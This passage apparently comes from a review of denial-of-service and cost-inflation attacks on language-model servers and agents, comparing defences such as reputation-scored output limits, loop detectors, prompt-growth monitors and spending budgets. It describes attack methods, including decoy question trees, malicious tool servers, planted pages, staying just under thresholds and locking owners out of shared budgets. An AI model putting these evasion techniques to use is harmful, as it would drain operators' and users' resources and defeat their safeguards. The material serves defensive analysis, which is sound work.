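where S is the user's score, S₀ the score of a new user, L_max the server's normal maximum and L_min twice the average honest reply. If honest replies average 500 tokens and the maximum is 16,000, a user whose score has fallen by half gets 8,500. Past that point, the system makes the end-of-sequence token more likely, especially if the text repeats itself. Only someone who controls the model server can do this.

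The tests used six open models on local machines, mostly with ten users who sent five requests each. Under AutoDoS, an attack that expands a question into a tree of smaller ones, the defence let honest users complete nearly 500 percent more requests per unit of time than serving requests in order of arrival, and about 200 percent more than rotation. The widely quoted 500 percent is therefore the best case, measured against the weakest alternative. Throughput across all requests rose by 160 percent on the smallest Llama model but only 23 percent on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen.

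*PD3F* describes its performance without an attack as comparable to the alternatives. This is fair for five of the models, where honest users' throughput was between 5 percent lower and 24 percent higher than with first-come, first-served scheduling. But on the 70-billion-parameter Llama it was 40 percent lower (0.38 against 0.63). An operator of that model would lose that much throughput every day to protect against an occasional attack.

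The design also doesn't slow the first malicious request from each account, because it measures a request when the request finishes, and a new user's score allows the maximum reply length. An attacker with many accounts could keep using new ones.

Giving each customer a separate memory quota is a simpler form of isolation and would block Fill and Squeeze. However, a busy customer can't use memory reserved for an idle one.

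### Detectors and false alarms

A detector could in principle stop an attack early without limiting everyone else. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that many proposed methods for reducing excessive output aim at efficiency in normal use, and only a smaller group is designed to resist attackers.

Filters that flag unusual text do poorly against a plausible tool server. Zhou and colleagues tried one based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a text. They set the threshold at the highest score among genuine tool descriptions, which was between 39 and 94 depending on the model. Their attack scored only 11 to 15, so the filter missed it.

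Repetitive output is easier to recognise. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Breaking the Loop* that models stuck in a loop show similar patterns in their internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs. They trained a small neural network to spot these patterns while the model writes. On six open models, the detector was right 95 percent of the time, with false alarms on 2.6 percent of normal cases. It needs access to the model's internals, and it was trained to detect loops, not the varied, sensible reasoning that a decoy problem can produce.

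Even a false-alarm rate of 2.6 percent means that most alarms are false when attacks are rare. If 100 of every 100,000 requests were attacks, the detector would flag about 2,600 honest requests, so only one alarm in 27 would be real even if it caught every attack. Ending a repetitive reply early may be harmless at that rate, but suspending accounts would harm honest users.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues monitor the size of the prompt instead. Their standard setting stops an agent if the prompt grows by more than 10,000 tokens between calls, or by more than 2,000 tokens and three times the size of the first prompt. This gave 2 false alarms in 1,050 benign runs, or 0.19 percent, which would mean about 190 in the same 100,000 requests. A fixed limit of 20,000 tokens gave no false alarms, but about 26 percent of an attack's cost had already been incurred by the time it acted, compared with 5 percent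 for a slightly modified growth rule.

These rates depend heavily on what honest users do. A typical model call in *TraceLab* read about 119,000 tokens of earlier text, six times that ceiling, so the same setting would stop ordinary coding work almost at once. Zhang, Xia and colleagues advise owners to derive their own thresholds. In their tests, a standard limit of five consecutive tool calls interrupted all 60 honest workflows of 8 to 12 steps. When the limit applied only if the prompt was also growing abnormally, it interrupted none, although the 10-cent budget still stopped seven.

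### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows a limit can stay just below it. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a malicious tool server, under limits on tokens and tool calls per session. The limits held, but most models still followed the attack and used as much of the allowance as they could, so the limit in effect determined how much each attacked task used.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues ran the most deliberate test of this kind. They wrote seven sequences of calls with full knowledge of the defence's thresholds, and designed six of them to avoid the growth rule. One grew by 9,999 tokens per call, one token below the limit, and hit the separate ceiling on prompt size at the third call. The most expensive sequence cost 10.5 cents, over the 10-cent budget, because the budget takes effect only after a call exceeds it.

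This was a calculation on prepared sequences, so no live attacker could adapt after being stopped and try again. The same limitation applies to the 41 recorded attacks that the defence stopped in every replay. In separate live tests, the defence intercepted 23 of 25 attack sessions, and a provider's own size limit stopped the other two.

An attacker can still run up costs while staying below the limit. The most expensive honest session in their priced tests cost 2.5 cents, so a 10-cent limit lets an attacker add at least 7.5 cents per task. At that rate, a page that a thousand agents read would cost their owners an extra $75. Without the limit, if each session cost as much as the worst one they measured ($3.40), the total would be about $3,400.

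The evidence for the other defences is weaker on this point. *PD3F* tested its defence against three older attacks, so none was designed to protect a reputation score, for example by mixing in requests that use few resources. The attacks on Bounded Autonomy were fixed in advance, so they did not adapt to its budgets. An attacker who knew about the recovery pool might try to use up all three recovery attempts early in the task.

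### Using the budget to lock out its owner

A shared budget gives the attacker another target. If a service can spend $100 a day and each user $5, twenty accounts can shut it down until midnight. Lowering the limit per user forces the attacker to use more accounts, but it also restricts honest customers. With 1,000 users, the highest equal limit that rules out a lockout is 10 cents each, less than a sixth of the cost of a median *TraceLab* session.

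An attacker who plants a page needs no accounts, because each victim's agent spends the victim's own allowance. The task budget matters most against this attack. One attacked laptop comparison costing $7.72 would use up a user's $5 daily allowance, while a limit of $1 per task would leave enough for four more tasks. Other users would lose nothing unless so many agents read the page that the service's budget ran out.

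Zhang, Xia and colleagues describe how a spending limit can prevent a large bill by interrupting a task, but they measured interruptions only on legitimate work. The number of accounts or planted pages needed to lock out a real service can therefore only be estimated by calculation so far. Their rule that the tightest limit always applies doesn't prevent a lockout, because when the service's budget runs out, the service stops for everyone, including users who have spent nothing.

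An owner can instead reserve part of the budget, much as Bounded Autonomy reserves 10 percent of a task's tokens for recovery. If $40 of the $100 were reserved for established customers, new accounts could exhaust only the other $60. Established customers would still have service, though less of it, and the owner would have time to find out who was spending the rest. The reserve doesn't protect them from a planted page, which reaches established customers as easily as new ones.
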